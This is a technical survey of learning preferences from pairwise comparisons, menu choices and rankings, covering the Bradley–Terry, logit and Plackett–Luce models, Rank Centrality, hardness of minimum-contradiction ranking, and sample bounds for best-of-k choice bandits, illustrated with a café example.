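# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons and from choices among many options

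## What a choice reveals about preferences

Preference elicitation means learning what a person wants, either by asking them or by watching what they pick. Economists use it to forecast demand for a new train line, and online shops use it to decide which products to recommend. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) has people compare two outcomes at a time to learn how they would weigh the goals of a transplant policy.

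We can learn a café customer's tastes by asking whether they prefer curry or soup, or by giving them a menu of ten dishes and noting what they order. If they say they prefer curry to soup, we learn how they rank one pair of dishes. If they order the curry from the menu, we learn that they prefer it to each of the other nine dishes, but not how they rank those nine.

The utility of an option is a number that measures how much a person values it. An option set is the group of k alternatives from which someone makes one choice. The catalogue is the whole collection of n items whose utilities the questioner wants to learn. For example, a café that rotates 200 dishes and lists 10 on each day's menu has a catalogue of n = 200 and option sets of k = 10.

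Answers come in three formats. A pairwise comparison shows which of two options the person prefers. A best-of-k choice shows only the person's favourite in a set of k. A pairwise comparison is therefore the case k = 2, and *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2019) treats it that way. A top-m ranking lists the person's m favourite options in order. Ten dishes, for example, form 45 pairs. Knowing the favourite determines which dish the person prefers in 9 of those pairs, knowing the top two in order determines it in 17, and knowing the complete ranking determines it in all 45.

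*Efficient Learning from Comparisons* (Maystre, 2018) gives two reasons to collect comparisons rather than scores. People find comparing easier than scoring, and it is hard to say what a restaurant rating of 3.5 stars means. Choices are also a by-product of ordinary behaviour, so a shop or a streaming service can record them without asking people any questions. An early study by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, from 1927, illustrates the first reason. He had 266 students compare 19 criminal offences two at a time, 171 pairs each, and built a scale of seriousness from the answers. If asked to score arson and homicide separately, most people would call both extremely serious, and their scores would not show which they consider worse.

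### From utilities to probabilities

People contradict themselves. The customer who ordered curry on Monday orders soup from the same menu on Tuesday. A random utility model allows for this by splitting the utility of each option i into a fixed part and a random part,

$$U_i = v_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and assuming that the person picks whichever option has the highest total on the day.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) describes two interpretations of the random part. Psychologists treated choice itself as random. McFadden, an economist who shared that year's Nobel prize for his work on such models, assumed that each person chooses deterministically and that the randomness represents whatever the analyst cannot observe. Under his interpretation, a probability of one half means that, in a population whose members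 are alike in everything the analyst has measured, half pick the curry. The formulas are the same under both interpretations. Looking back in ACCESS Magazine, McFadden credited the psychological work of Thurstone, Marschak and Luce as his starting point.

What the choice probabilities look like depends on the distribution of the random parts. Suppose that they are independent of each other and that each follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value below x is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Then the probability of choosing i from the option set S takes a very simple form:

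$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j}, \qquad \text{where } w_i = e^{v_i}.$$

In the multinomial logit model, each option has a positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options, called the normalising sum. Multiplying every weight by the same positive constant leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. As the random parts of the options' utilities shrink relative to the fixed parts, the largest weight increasingly dominates the sum, and in the limit the person always picks the best option.

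With two options the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_i - v_j)}},$$

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace its later use through journal citations, wine tasting, animal behaviour and the training of large language models. Thurstone's own model has normally distributed noise in place of Gumbel noise. In practice, they report, the two usually give very similar fits, so with pairs the choice between them is mostly one of convenience.

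Now suppose the café has three dishes: curry with weight 3, soup with weight 2 and salad with weight 1. The weights on the full menu add up to 6. The table shows the choice probabilities for every menu with at least two of the dishes.

| Menu | Curry | Soup | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry, soup, salad | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Curry, soup | 3/5 | 2/5 | – |
| Curry, salad | 3/4 | – | 1/4 |
| Soup, salad | – | 2/3 | 1/3 |

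Rankings need one more step. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by repeated choice: pick a favourite from the set, remove it, pick a favourite from what remains, and so on. The probability of a top-m ranking $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_m$ is the product of the separate choice probabilities,

$$P(i_1, \dots, i_m \mid S) = \prod_{r=1}^{m} \frac{w_{i_r}}{\sum_{j \in S_r} w_j},$$

where $S_r$ is the set that remains after the first r − 1 picks. The order curry, soup, salad therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, since the last place needs no choice. The reverse order has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15.

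The same weights apply to pairwise comparisons, menu choices and rankings. For example, three of the six possible rankings place curry above soup, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10. These add up to 3/5, which is also the probability of choosing curry over soup in a direct comparison. A questioner can therefore combine all three kinds of answer in one dataset and fit a single set of weights.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

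In the first two rows of the table, the probabilities of choosing curry and soup are 1/2 and 1/3 on the full menu, and 3/5 and 2/5 on the short menu. The odds are 3 to 2 in both cases. On any menu, the two probabilities have the same normalising sum as their denominator, which cancels in their ratio, so the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

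The psychologist Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that the converse also holds, so any choice model that has this property and gives every option some chance must take the weight-over-sum form. Maystre proves it in a few lines. If one dish, say the salad, serves as a reference, the weight of every other dish can be defined as its odds against the salad in a direct comparison. Under IIA, those odds stay the same on every larger menu that includes the salad, and dividing them gives the odds between any two other dishes. Since the probabilities on a menu must add up to one, the odds determine all of them.

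A catalogue of 20 dishes allows 1,048,555 different menus of two or more, but 19 odds fix the choice probabilities on all of them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that an analyst who cares only about curry and soup can discard every order for salad and still estimate the odds between the two correctly, given enough data.

The drawback is that the model is rigid about how people substitute one thing for another. If the café runs out of curry, soup rises from 1/3 to 2/3 and salad from 1/6 to 1/3. Both double, regardless of which is more like curry. *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation* (2026) describes the same pattern in a supermarket, where the model predicts that when one product's price rises, customers will switch to the others in proportion to their earlier popularity. But real shoppers who give up one brand of cola mostly buy another cola.

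In the standard illustration, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so each has probability 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color, which the commuter does not care about. All three options now have equal weights, so the logit formula gives the car a probability of 1/3, down from 1/2, and each bus 1/3. The sensible answer is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020), which replaces the car with a bicycle, notes that a model with normally distributed noise can produce this answer. The economist Gerard Debreu was the first to raise this kind of objection, in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

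A logit model can also mispredict choices when an option is removed. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) gives the example of a traveller who takes the car half the time and each of two nearly empty buses, one red and one blue, a quarter of the time. If the blue bus is withdrawn, a logit model fitted to her earlier choices predicts that she will drive with probability 2/3. Her predicted probability of taking a bus falls from 1/2 to 1/3, even though the red bus has plenty of room.

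The error comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. Unobserved circumstances that make the red bus attractive, such as heavy rain or a stop outside the front door, also make the blue bus attractive. The random utility framework can accommodate this if the random parts of the two buses are correlated, but the simple formula no longer holds. Asking more pairwise questions would not reveal the problem, because some preferences cannot be learned from pairs. In the bus example, every pair splits evenly under both the right model and the wrong one.

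Maystre considers the IIA restriction acceptable for catalogues with very many items, and perhaps unavoidable, because a richer model would have too many unknowns to estimate. That is a fair point about data, but near-duplicates are also most common in large catalogues, which makes the restriction harder to accept than this argument suggests. Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test in 1984 that fits the model once on the full option set and once on a subset. If IIA holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

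Some behaviour violates not only IIA but every random utility model of the kind above, however its random parts are correlated. In these models, adding an option can never raise the probability that someone chooses an existing one. But if a diner always orders the middle-priced wine and the restaurant adds an expensive bottle to the list, the diner moves up to a wine they had previously passed over. *Comparison-Based Choices* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander, 2017) studies rules of this sort, in which the choice depends on how the available options compare with each other. Its main result is that when the options lie along a single dimension, such as price, an algorithm can in many settings learn such a rule as efficiently as it learns the rule "take the largest".

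### What "large" means, and what it costs

"Choosing from a large set" can describe quite different situations. In the simplest, k is large, as when a person looks over all thirty dishes on a long menu. In another, the catalogue is large and n can run to thousands, but each question shows only two items. Maystre describes two online projects of this second kind. One asked which of two animated images better expressed an emotion, and the other asked people to compare city neighbourhoods. Each gathered millions of answers about thousands of objects.

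Some option sets are combinatorial, meaning that a rule defines the options instead of a list. If a customer can combine any of thirty dishes into a meal, there are 2³⁰ possible meals, a little over a billion, before a budget rules some of them out. Even when there are this many options, a question can involve only two of them. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), the most common question in such settings asks people to compare two complete solutions (here, two meals), because that is easier for them. The utility of a solution is typically a weighted sum of a few features, so learning the preferences means estimating those weights.

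Learning preferences also requires several kinds of resources, and they do not rise and fall together. The most obvious is sample complexity, the number of questions a person must answer before the estimates reach a stated accuracy. Thurstone's 19 offences needed 171 comparisons to cover every pair once. A catalogue of 1,000 items would need 499,500, which is too many to ask of anyone. Assumptions about the structure of preferences can greatly reduce this number. If utility is a weighted sum of d features, the number can depend on d and the error ε tolerated in the weights, instead of on the catalogue size. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* proves that the number of comparisons must then grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). At that rate, halving the error takes only a fixed number of extra questions per feature.

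A second problem is the computation that each answer requires. To learn from an order of curry, a computer must work out how probable that order was under the current weights, which means computing the normalising sum. The sum has one term per option, so it is trivial for a menu of ten dishes, but for the billion meals it has a billion terms, and the computer may have to recompute it every time the weights change.

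The third difficulty is choosing the next question. The best question is the one whose answer will most improve the eventual recommendation, and finding it means comparing the possible questions. A catalogue of 1,000 items offers 499,500 possible pairs but about 8.25 trillion sets of five. Vendrov and colleagues, who are concerned with catalogues of millions of items, say that an exhaustive search takes too much computation even for pairs once the catalogue is moderately large. So a longer menu can reduce the number of questions a person has to answer, but it makes each question far harder to select.

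### Easy and hard computations

Computer scientists classify algorithms by how fast their running time grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n², where doubling the input quadruples the work. An algorithm takes exponential time if its steps grow like 2ⁿ, so that each extra item doubles the work. For 30 items, an n² algorithm takes 900 steps and a 2ⁿ algorithm takes about a billion. For 60 items, the numbers are 3,600 and about a billion billion, a gap too large for a faster computer to close.

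A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. These include thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems that people have worked on for decades. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and good software often solves the instances that come up in practice, sometimes in seconds.

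Finding the best meal within a budget is NP-hard, even when each dish has a known price and utility and the utilities simply add up. Finding the best dish on a printed menu takes only one pass, however long the menu is. The menu lists every option, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the input. The input to a budget problem with thirty dishes lists the dishes, their prices and the spending limit, but not the billion or so meals the dishes can form.

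## Learning from pairwise comparisons: why it is usually cheap and when it is not

If a person's answers never contradict each other, a computer can rank a catalogue of dishes by inserting them one at a time into a sorted list. To place a new dish, the computer asks the person to compare it with the dish in the middle of the list. The answer rules out half of the possible positions. Each further question uses the middle of the remaining half, so a dish joins a list of 500 after at most nine comparisons. Ranking 1,000 dishes this way takes at most 8,977 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500.

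No method can do much better without further assumptions. A thousand dishes have 1,000! possible orders, and a comparison with two possible answers can at best halve the number of remaining orders, so some orders need at least 8,530 comparisons. For n items, both this lower limit and the number of comparisons used in sorting grow in proportion to n log n.

If people sometimes answer wrongly, the computer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. *Sorting from Noisy Information* (2009) notes that about log n repetitions of each question are enough, for a total on the order of n log² n, and that more sophisticated methods need only on the order of n log n. This assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful for one person who remembers their earlier answer, but more plausible when each repetition goes to a different customer. Maystre shows that Quicksort, a standard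 sorting algorithm, works well under Bradley–Terry noise even without repeating questions, given some assumptions about how the utilities are spread out.

Knowing the features of the items can reduce the number of questions much further. In an ideal-point model, each item is a point in a space of d features, and a person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point. Most orderings of the items are impossible under this model. *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Tatli, Chen and Vinayak, 2024) states that ranking n items then takes on the order of d log n comparisons. For 1,000 dishes with five features, d log₂ n is about 50.

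### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Sorting produces an order but no utilities, and it requires control over the questions. When the answers are noisy and already collected, the usual approach is to find the utilities under which the Bradley–Terry model makes those answers most probable. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, is a sum with one term per answer:

$$\ell(v) = \sum_{\text{answers } i \text{ over } j} \left[ v_i - \log\left(e^{v_i} + e^{v_j}\right) \right].$$

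Each term contains only two utilities, so if a customer prefers curry to soup, the computer can process that answer using only the utilities of those two dishes, whether the catalogue holds ten dishes or a million.

The log-likelihood is also easy to maximise. Each term depends only on the difference between the two utilities, and its second derivative with respect to that difference is −p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that i wins. This is never positive, so each term is concave, and so is their sum. Any local maximum is therefore a global maximum, and an algorithm that moves uphill with suitable step sizes reaches the best fit.

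But a best fit does not always exist. If the curry has won every comparison it took part in, raising its utility always makes the answers more probable, so its estimated utility grows without limit. Zermelo showed that there is one best set of utilities, up to adding a constant to all of them, if and only if the items cannot be split into two groups such that no item in the first group has ever beaten an item in the second. When they can be split this way, analysts usually add a small penalty for extreme utilities.

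### Rank Centrality

Simulating a random walk is a faster alternative to maximizing the log-likelihood. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) builds a graph with one node per item and an edge between any two items that someone has compared. A walker on this graph tends to move from losers to winners. The algorithm has four steps.

1. For each compared pair, compute $a_{ij}$, the fraction of comparisons in which j beat i.
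2. Find D, the largest number of different opponents that any item has faced. Let the walker at item i move to item j with probability $a_{ij}/D$, and stay at i with the remaining probability.
3. Start with the walker equally likely to be anywhere, and recompute the probabilities of its position after each move until they stop changing.
4. Use these final probabilities as the estimated weights.

In the café example, curry, soup and salad have weights 3, 2 and 1. If customers have compared each pair so often that the fractions match the model exactly, soup beats curry in 2/5 of their comparisons. Each dish has two opponents, so D = 2, and the walker moves from curry to soup with probability (2/5)/2 = 1/5 and from soup to curry with probability (3/5)/2 = 3/10. If the walker starts at each dish with probability 1/3, its probabilities of being at curry, soup and salad are 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19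 after one move, and 0.48, 0.34 and 0.17 after two. They converge to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the true weights divided by their sum.

The method works because, at the true weights, the walker moves between any two items equally often in each direction. If the walker is at curry half the time and at soup a third of the time, it goes from curry to soup on 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10 of all moves, and from soup to curry on 1/3 × 3/10 = 1/10 of them. With real data the fractions are only approximately right, and so are the weights.

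For randomly chosen pairs, Negahban and colleagues bound the error. Let each item face c opponents on average, with k comparisons per pair. With high probability, the relative error in the weights is at most a constant times

$$b^{5/2} \sqrt{\frac{\log n}{ck}},$$

where b is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. To keep the error fixed as the catalogue grows, each item needs a number of comparisons proportional to log n, for a total of about n log n. Fewer random pairs would probably leave the graph disconnected, and then no algorithm could rank the separate parts against each other.

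The factor $b^{5/2}$ multiplies the bound by 316 when the ratio $b$ is 10, but in simulations with 400 items and that same ratio, Rank Centrality was about as accurate as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ranking items by the fraction of comparisons they won was less accurate. Some of its error remained no matter how often each pair was compared, because an item that happened to face weak opponents was ranked too high.

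The number of comparisons needed also depends on which pairs are compared. If customers compare main courses with each other and desserts with each other, and only one pair connects the two groups, then the relative weights of the groups depend entirely on that pair. Negahban and colleagues measure such bottlenecks by the spectral gap ξ of the graph, which is small when a random walk takes a long time to reach every part of it. Their bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/ξ². Maystre later showed that Rank Centrality approximates maximum likelihood, and that repeating it with suitably updated transition rates converges to the exact maximum.

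### Comparisons as halfspaces

When utility is a weighted sum of features, let x be the list of an option's features and β the list of a person's weights, so that the utility is β · x. A person who answers without noise prefers x to y exactly when

$$\beta \cdot (x - y) > 0.$$

The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two feature lists. Each answer restricts β to one side of a plane through the origin, a region called a halfspace. This restriction is a linear constraint, so a linear program can find weights that satisfy all the answers in polynomial time.

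For example, suppose that the café scores each dish from 0 to 1 for flavour and for healthiness.

| Dish | Flavour | Healthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Soup | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Pizza | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Salad | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lasagne | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The two weights are positive and add up to 1, so only the flavour weight f is unknown. A customer prefers curry to soup. The difference between the dishes is (0.3, −0.4), so 0.3f > 0.4(1 − f), which means that f is above 4/7, or about 0.57. The customer also prefers salad to pizza, so 0.3f < 0.7(1 − f), which means that f is below 0.7. A good third question is whether the customer prefers lasagne or salad, because the answer depends on whether f is above or below 7/11, almost exactly the middle of the remaining range. Asking the customer to choose between lasagne and pizza would be useless, because lasagne has more flavour and is equally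 healthy, so every customer with positive weights prefers it.

### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Useless questions like this one are central to a result by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*. They separate the goal of predicting which option a person really prefers in new pairs from the same source as the old ones from that of recovering the feature weights. A questioner needs the weights to predict choices between quite different options. They also distinguish a passive learner, who receives pairs drawn at random from an unknown distribution, from an active learner, who chooses the pairs.

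If answers are noiseless, a passive learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε of them, up to a factor logarithmic in 1/ε, to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new pairs with probability at least 1 − δ.

Recovering the weights can be impossible even without noise. Suppose that in every pair, one option is better on every feature, as with lasagne and pizza if lasagne were also a little healthier. The learner can predict every answer correctly, but it cannot learn from any number of such answers whether the customer cares more about flavour or health.

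Noise changes both results. For prediction, the difficulty is that a person choosing between two almost equally good options is nearly tossing a coin. If the distribution produces mostly such pairs, learning which option is truly better can take a number of answers exponential in 1/ε. Ge and colleagues prove this for every noise distribution whose cumulative distribution function is continuous at zero, which includes the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Prediction becomes feasible again if near-ties are rare. The formal requirement, called the Tsybakov condition, is that the share of pairs with an error probability within t of one half is at most

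$$A\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

for some constants A > 0 and 0 ≤ α < 1. They show that Bradley–Terry and Thurstone noise lead to a condition of this kind when the features are spread out smoothly, without heavy concentrations or long tails.

Noise of a known form helps recover the weights. A noiseless answer shows only which option has the higher utility, but under the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of an answer also shows by how much. If 60% of answers favour curry over soup, the utility gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Even pairs in which one option is better on every feature are informative, because people choose the worse option more often when the gap is small. Building on earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, Ge and colleagues show that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(d + \log(1/\delta))/N}$ after N answers. This requires the feature differences to vary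 in every direction and the noise model to be right. If people make mistakes for some other reason, such as not reading the menu, the frequencies no longer measure utility gaps.

An active learner can avoid the uninformative pairs. When the answers contain no noise, the algorithm tracks the region of weights still consistent with them and asks a question that cuts this region roughly in half, as the third café question did. It repeats this along each dimension. About d log(√d/ε) questions are enough to estimate the weights to within a distance ε of their true values, which is close to the minimum of order d log(1/ε).

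When answers are noisy, the active algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, it treats the true weights as close to the dividing plane and stops searching in that direction. This method has a guarantee, but it can require many repetitions. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the bound on repetitions for each question grows roughly like d/ε², so halving the error quadruples the bound. A passive learner with varied pairs and a correct noise model needs only about d/ε² answers in total. In that case, choosing the pairs has the proven advantage that the learner no longer depends on receiving varied ones, but it has not been proven to reduce the number of answers. The algorithm must also be able to offer options with whatever features it requires, and a café may not have a suitable dish.

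### The ranking with the fewest contradictions

Someone who distrusts the Bradley–Terry model might prefer a simpler criterion and choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. That ranking is much harder to compute.

Suppose that customers prefer curry to soup, soup to salad, and salad to curry. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. Of the six possible rankings, three contradict one preference and three contradict two. We can check every ranking of three dishes by hand, but 20 dishes have about 2.4 billion billion rankings. Cycles can also overlap, so that reversing one preference breaks several of them.

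Computer scientists represent each comparison as an arrow from the preferred item to the other. A ranking that agrees with every answer exists exactly when the arrows form no cycles. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and the smallest such set contains exactly the answers that the best ranking contradicts. Lawler and Karp showed that finding this smallest set is NP-hard in general. It remains NP-hard even for tournaments, where the data contain exactly one answer for every pair, as Alon proved in *Ranking tournaments* and Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo proved in *The minimum feedback arc set problem is NP-hard for tournaments*.

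Good approximations exist for tournaments. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, proved that sorting the items by their number of wins contradicts at most five times as many answers as the best ranking. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006), in *How to rank with few errors*, found a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the best ranking, but its running time rises doubly exponentially as that percentage shrinks. When some pairs are missing, the best known approximation factor grows slowly with the number of items, according to Song, Yang and Zang (2026), in *Tournament Ranking*. They also give an exact algorithm for tournaments that contain none of four small forbidden patterns. Its running time is polynomial but of order n⁹, which is a billion billion steps for 100 items.

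The same answers are easy to process with the Bradley–Terry model but hard when the criterion is the number of contradicted answers. The model handles the three-dish cycle by giving all three dishes equal weights. It can do this because utilities vary continuously and the penalty for a contradicted answer depends on the size of the gap in utility. Counting contradictions doesn't allow this compromise, because a ranking either contradicts an answer or does not.

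NP-hardness is also only a worst-case result. The problem is much easier if a true order exists and people answer each question correctly with a fixed probability above one half. Negahban and colleagues cite an algorithm by Braverman and Mossel that produces an ordering under these conditions from about n log n well-chosen comparisons.

### Comparing bundles

Pairwise comparisons can also be hard to learn from when the options are bundles, because a bundle's value need not be the sum of its items' values. If it is the sum, each of the n items is a feature that is either present or absent, and the halfspace method applies with n features. But a customer who already has rice and potatoes gains less from bread than one who has only soup. A value function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item never adds more value to a bundle than to a smaller bundle contained in it.

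Balcan, Vitercik and White (2016), in *Learning Combinatorial Functions from Pairwise Comparisons*, study how well a learner can predict comparisons between bundles for various kinds of value function. The learner receives randomly drawn bundles and may ask which of any two is better. It must then predict the answer for new random pairs, and it may be wrong on only a small fraction ε of them. Errors don't count when the two bundles' values are within a factor α of each other. The table gives the α they achieve and the number of sampled bundles needed, ignoring logarithmic factors.

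| Assumption about bundle values | Factor α | Sampled bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up | 1 | n/ε³ |
| Only groups of at most k items interact | 1 | nᵏ/ε² |
| Diminishing returns, with curvature κ | the smaller of √n and 1/(1 − κ) | n/ε³ |
| Diminishing returns (submodular) | √n | n/ε³ |
| A bundle is worth at most the sum of its parts (subadditive) | √n log n | n/ε³ |

With 100 items and diminishing returns, the guarantee covers only pairs in which one bundle is worth at least ten times as much as the other. This is very weak, since most interesting choices are between bundles closer in value. The curvature κ is the largest fraction of its stand-alone value that an item can lose when added to other items. If every item always keeps at least half of its stand-alone value, κ is at most 1/2 and the factor falls from ten to two.

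The algorithm relies on the fact that a weighted sum of the items, raised to some power, approximates each of these value functions to within a factor α. If two bundles' values differ by more than that factor, the more valuable bundle must also have the larger weighted sum. The learner does not know the values, so it cannot tell which bundles are that far apart. Instead, it sets aside some of the sampled bundles as landmarks and sorts them by asking for comparisons. For every two landmarks, it looks for item weights and a threshold that separate all sampled bundles worse than the lower landmark from all those better than the upper one. It keeps the landmark pairs for which this succeeds and discards any pair that encloses a narrower successful one. To compare two new bundles, it looks for a remaining threshold that separates them.

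Balcan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better on submodular functions in general. They construct a very large family of bundles, each containing about $n^{1/3}$ items, whose values can be set high or low in any pattern without violating diminishing returns. Knowing the values of some bundles therefore doesn't help predict the others, and after any polynomial number of samples the learner can only guess the values of most of them. This rules out a factor smaller than about $n^{1/3}/\log n$, however much computing power is available.

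Balcan and colleagues know of no method that approximates submodular functions to within a factor better than √n, even when the learner sees the exact value of every sampled bundle. Pairwise answers are therefore not the main cause of this difficulty.

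## How many answers larger option sets save

Suppose a questioner wants to find a customer's favourite among 100 dishes, and the customer always answers correctly. Every dish except the favourite has to lose at least once, because a dish that has not lost could still be the favourite. A pairwise comparison produces one loser, so the search takes 99 comparisons. If the customer instead chooses from ten dishes at a time, each choice produces nine losers. The questioner can keep the winner, replace the other nine dishes with new ones, and finish after 11 choices. In general, one choice from k options replaces k − 1 pairwise comparisons.

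Larger menus help less when the questioner wants to rank all 100 dishes. A choice from ten dishes can at best divide the number of remaining orders by ten, so some of the 100! orders need at least 158 such choices, or at least 525 pairwise comparisons. The lower limit is therefore smaller by a factor of 3.3 rather than nine.

Information theorists express the same count in bits. An answer with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit, and a best-of-k choice carries at most log₂ k bits, which is 3.3 for ten dishes. A complete ranking of ten dishes carries up to 21.8 bits, because they have 3,628,800 possible orders. With such rankings, the lower limit for ordering the whole catalogue falls to 25 answers.

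### Finding the favourite from noisy answers

Noise can remove most of the saving from best-of-k choices. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) study a questioner who shows k of the n items in each round, sees which one wins under the Plackett–Luce model, and uses the answers so far to pick the next k. To be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the questioner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return an item that would beat the true favourite with probability above 1/2 − ε in a direct comparison. If ε is 0.1, any item with more than two thirds of the favourite's weight is good enough.

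They prove that every method with this guarantee needs, for some set of weights, a number of answers of order at least

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The set size k does not appear in this bound, which has the same order as the bound for pairs.

Their simplest algorithm, Trace-the-Best, shows where the saving goes. Like the noiseless search, it keeps a running winner and shows it with k − 1 new items. But it has to show each menu many times, and it replaces the running winner only if the item with the most wins is clearly ahead of it. To be safe, it shows each menu

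$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

times. Larger menus mean fewer menus but more repetitions of each. For 100 dishes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs 99 pairs at about 3,300 answers each, or 328,000 answers in total. With menus of ten it needs 11 menus at about 16,600 answers each, or 182,000 in total. These are worst-case guarantees, so their absolute size matters less than their ratio. The ninefold saving has shrunk to a factor of 1.8. In general the total is proportional to k/(k − 1), so even a menu that lists the whole catalogue saves less than half of the answers.

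Trace-the-Best exceeds the lower bound by a factor logarithmic in n. Another algorithm, Halving-Battle, matches the bound up to a constant factor. It splits the items into groups of k, shows each group repeatedly, drops the items with fewer wins than the group's median, and regroups the survivors. It works only if sets smaller than k are allowed.

### Why near-equal options cancel the gain

Suppose the k options on a menu have almost equal weights, so each wins about 1/k of the time. In a logit model, one answer gives p(1 − p) of information about an option's utility, where p is the option's probability of winning. The same quantity set the curvature of the log-likelihood for pairs. It is 1/4 for a dish in a pair, but 1/10 × 9/10 = 0.09 for a dish on a menu of ten, because the dish usually loses and an expected loss adds little information.

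A menu of ten makes up for this by testing more dishes at once. Adding up the information over all k dishes gives

$$k \times \frac{1}{k}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{k},$$

which is 0.5 for a pair, 0.9 for a menu of ten, and never more than 1. The ratio of 0.9 to 0.5 is the factor of 1.8 found above.

The proof of the lower bound is similar. It compares two catalogues that differ only in the weight of one dish, which is ordinary in one and the favourite in the other. Telling them apart takes on the order of k/ε² menus that include this dish. The same is true of each of the n dishes, so the dishes must appear about nk/ε² times in all. Each menu shows k dishes, so the questioner needs about n/ε² menus.

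Saha and Gopalan also give the heuristic explanation that a winner carries only about log k bits. That limit alone would still allow menus of ten to reduce the number of answers needed by a factor of 3.3. The lower bound is stricter because, when dishes are nearly equal, most of those bits reflect the customer's mood that day rather than the dishes.

### What rankings add

A ranking avoids this limit because it contains several choices. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the second choice is as informative as a new answer about a menu of k − 1 dishes, and so on down the ranking. The table adds up the information from these choices, again for dishes with almost equal weights.

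| Answer | Possible outcomes | Maximum bits | Equivalent number of pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of ten | 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Top three of ten, in order | 720 | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| Complete order of ten | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 14.1 |

A top-three ranking is thus worth about three best-of-ten choices. Saha and Gopalan prove the general version. With top-m rankings, the lower bound falls to order

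$$\frac{n}{m\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

and adapted versions of their algorithms come within a logarithmic factor of it. The number of rounds therefore falls by about a factor of m, and k matters only because it limits how large m can be.

*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) shows the same pattern when the goal is to order the whole catalogue. The questioner may put two items in the wrong order only if their weights differ by less than ε, on a scale where the largest weight is 1. With best-of-k choices, this takes on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) answers for any k, and top-m rankings again divide that number by m.

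Their algorithms first find one good item, called the pivot, and put it on every menu. They measure each other item's strength relative to the pivot, so they don't need to compare those items directly with each other. One version counts an item's wins between successive wins of the pivot. In the café with weights 3, 2 and 1 for curry, soup and salad, customers order on average three curries and two soups between one salad and the next. These averages are the weights relative to salad, and by IIA they would be the same on a longer menu.

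*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger saving, a factor of k, when each person ranks all k items. This corresponds to the case m = k, so it does not contradict the finding that set size doesn't matter.

They also attempt a harder problem, in which each customer has their own utilities. They arrange these in a table with one row per customer and one column per dish, and assume that r hidden features of customers and dishes explain the table. With 1,000 customers, 1,000 dishes and five features, the table has a million entries but only about 10,000 unknowns. A complete ranking of k dishes counts as about k observations, so one ranking of ten dishes from each customer is enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

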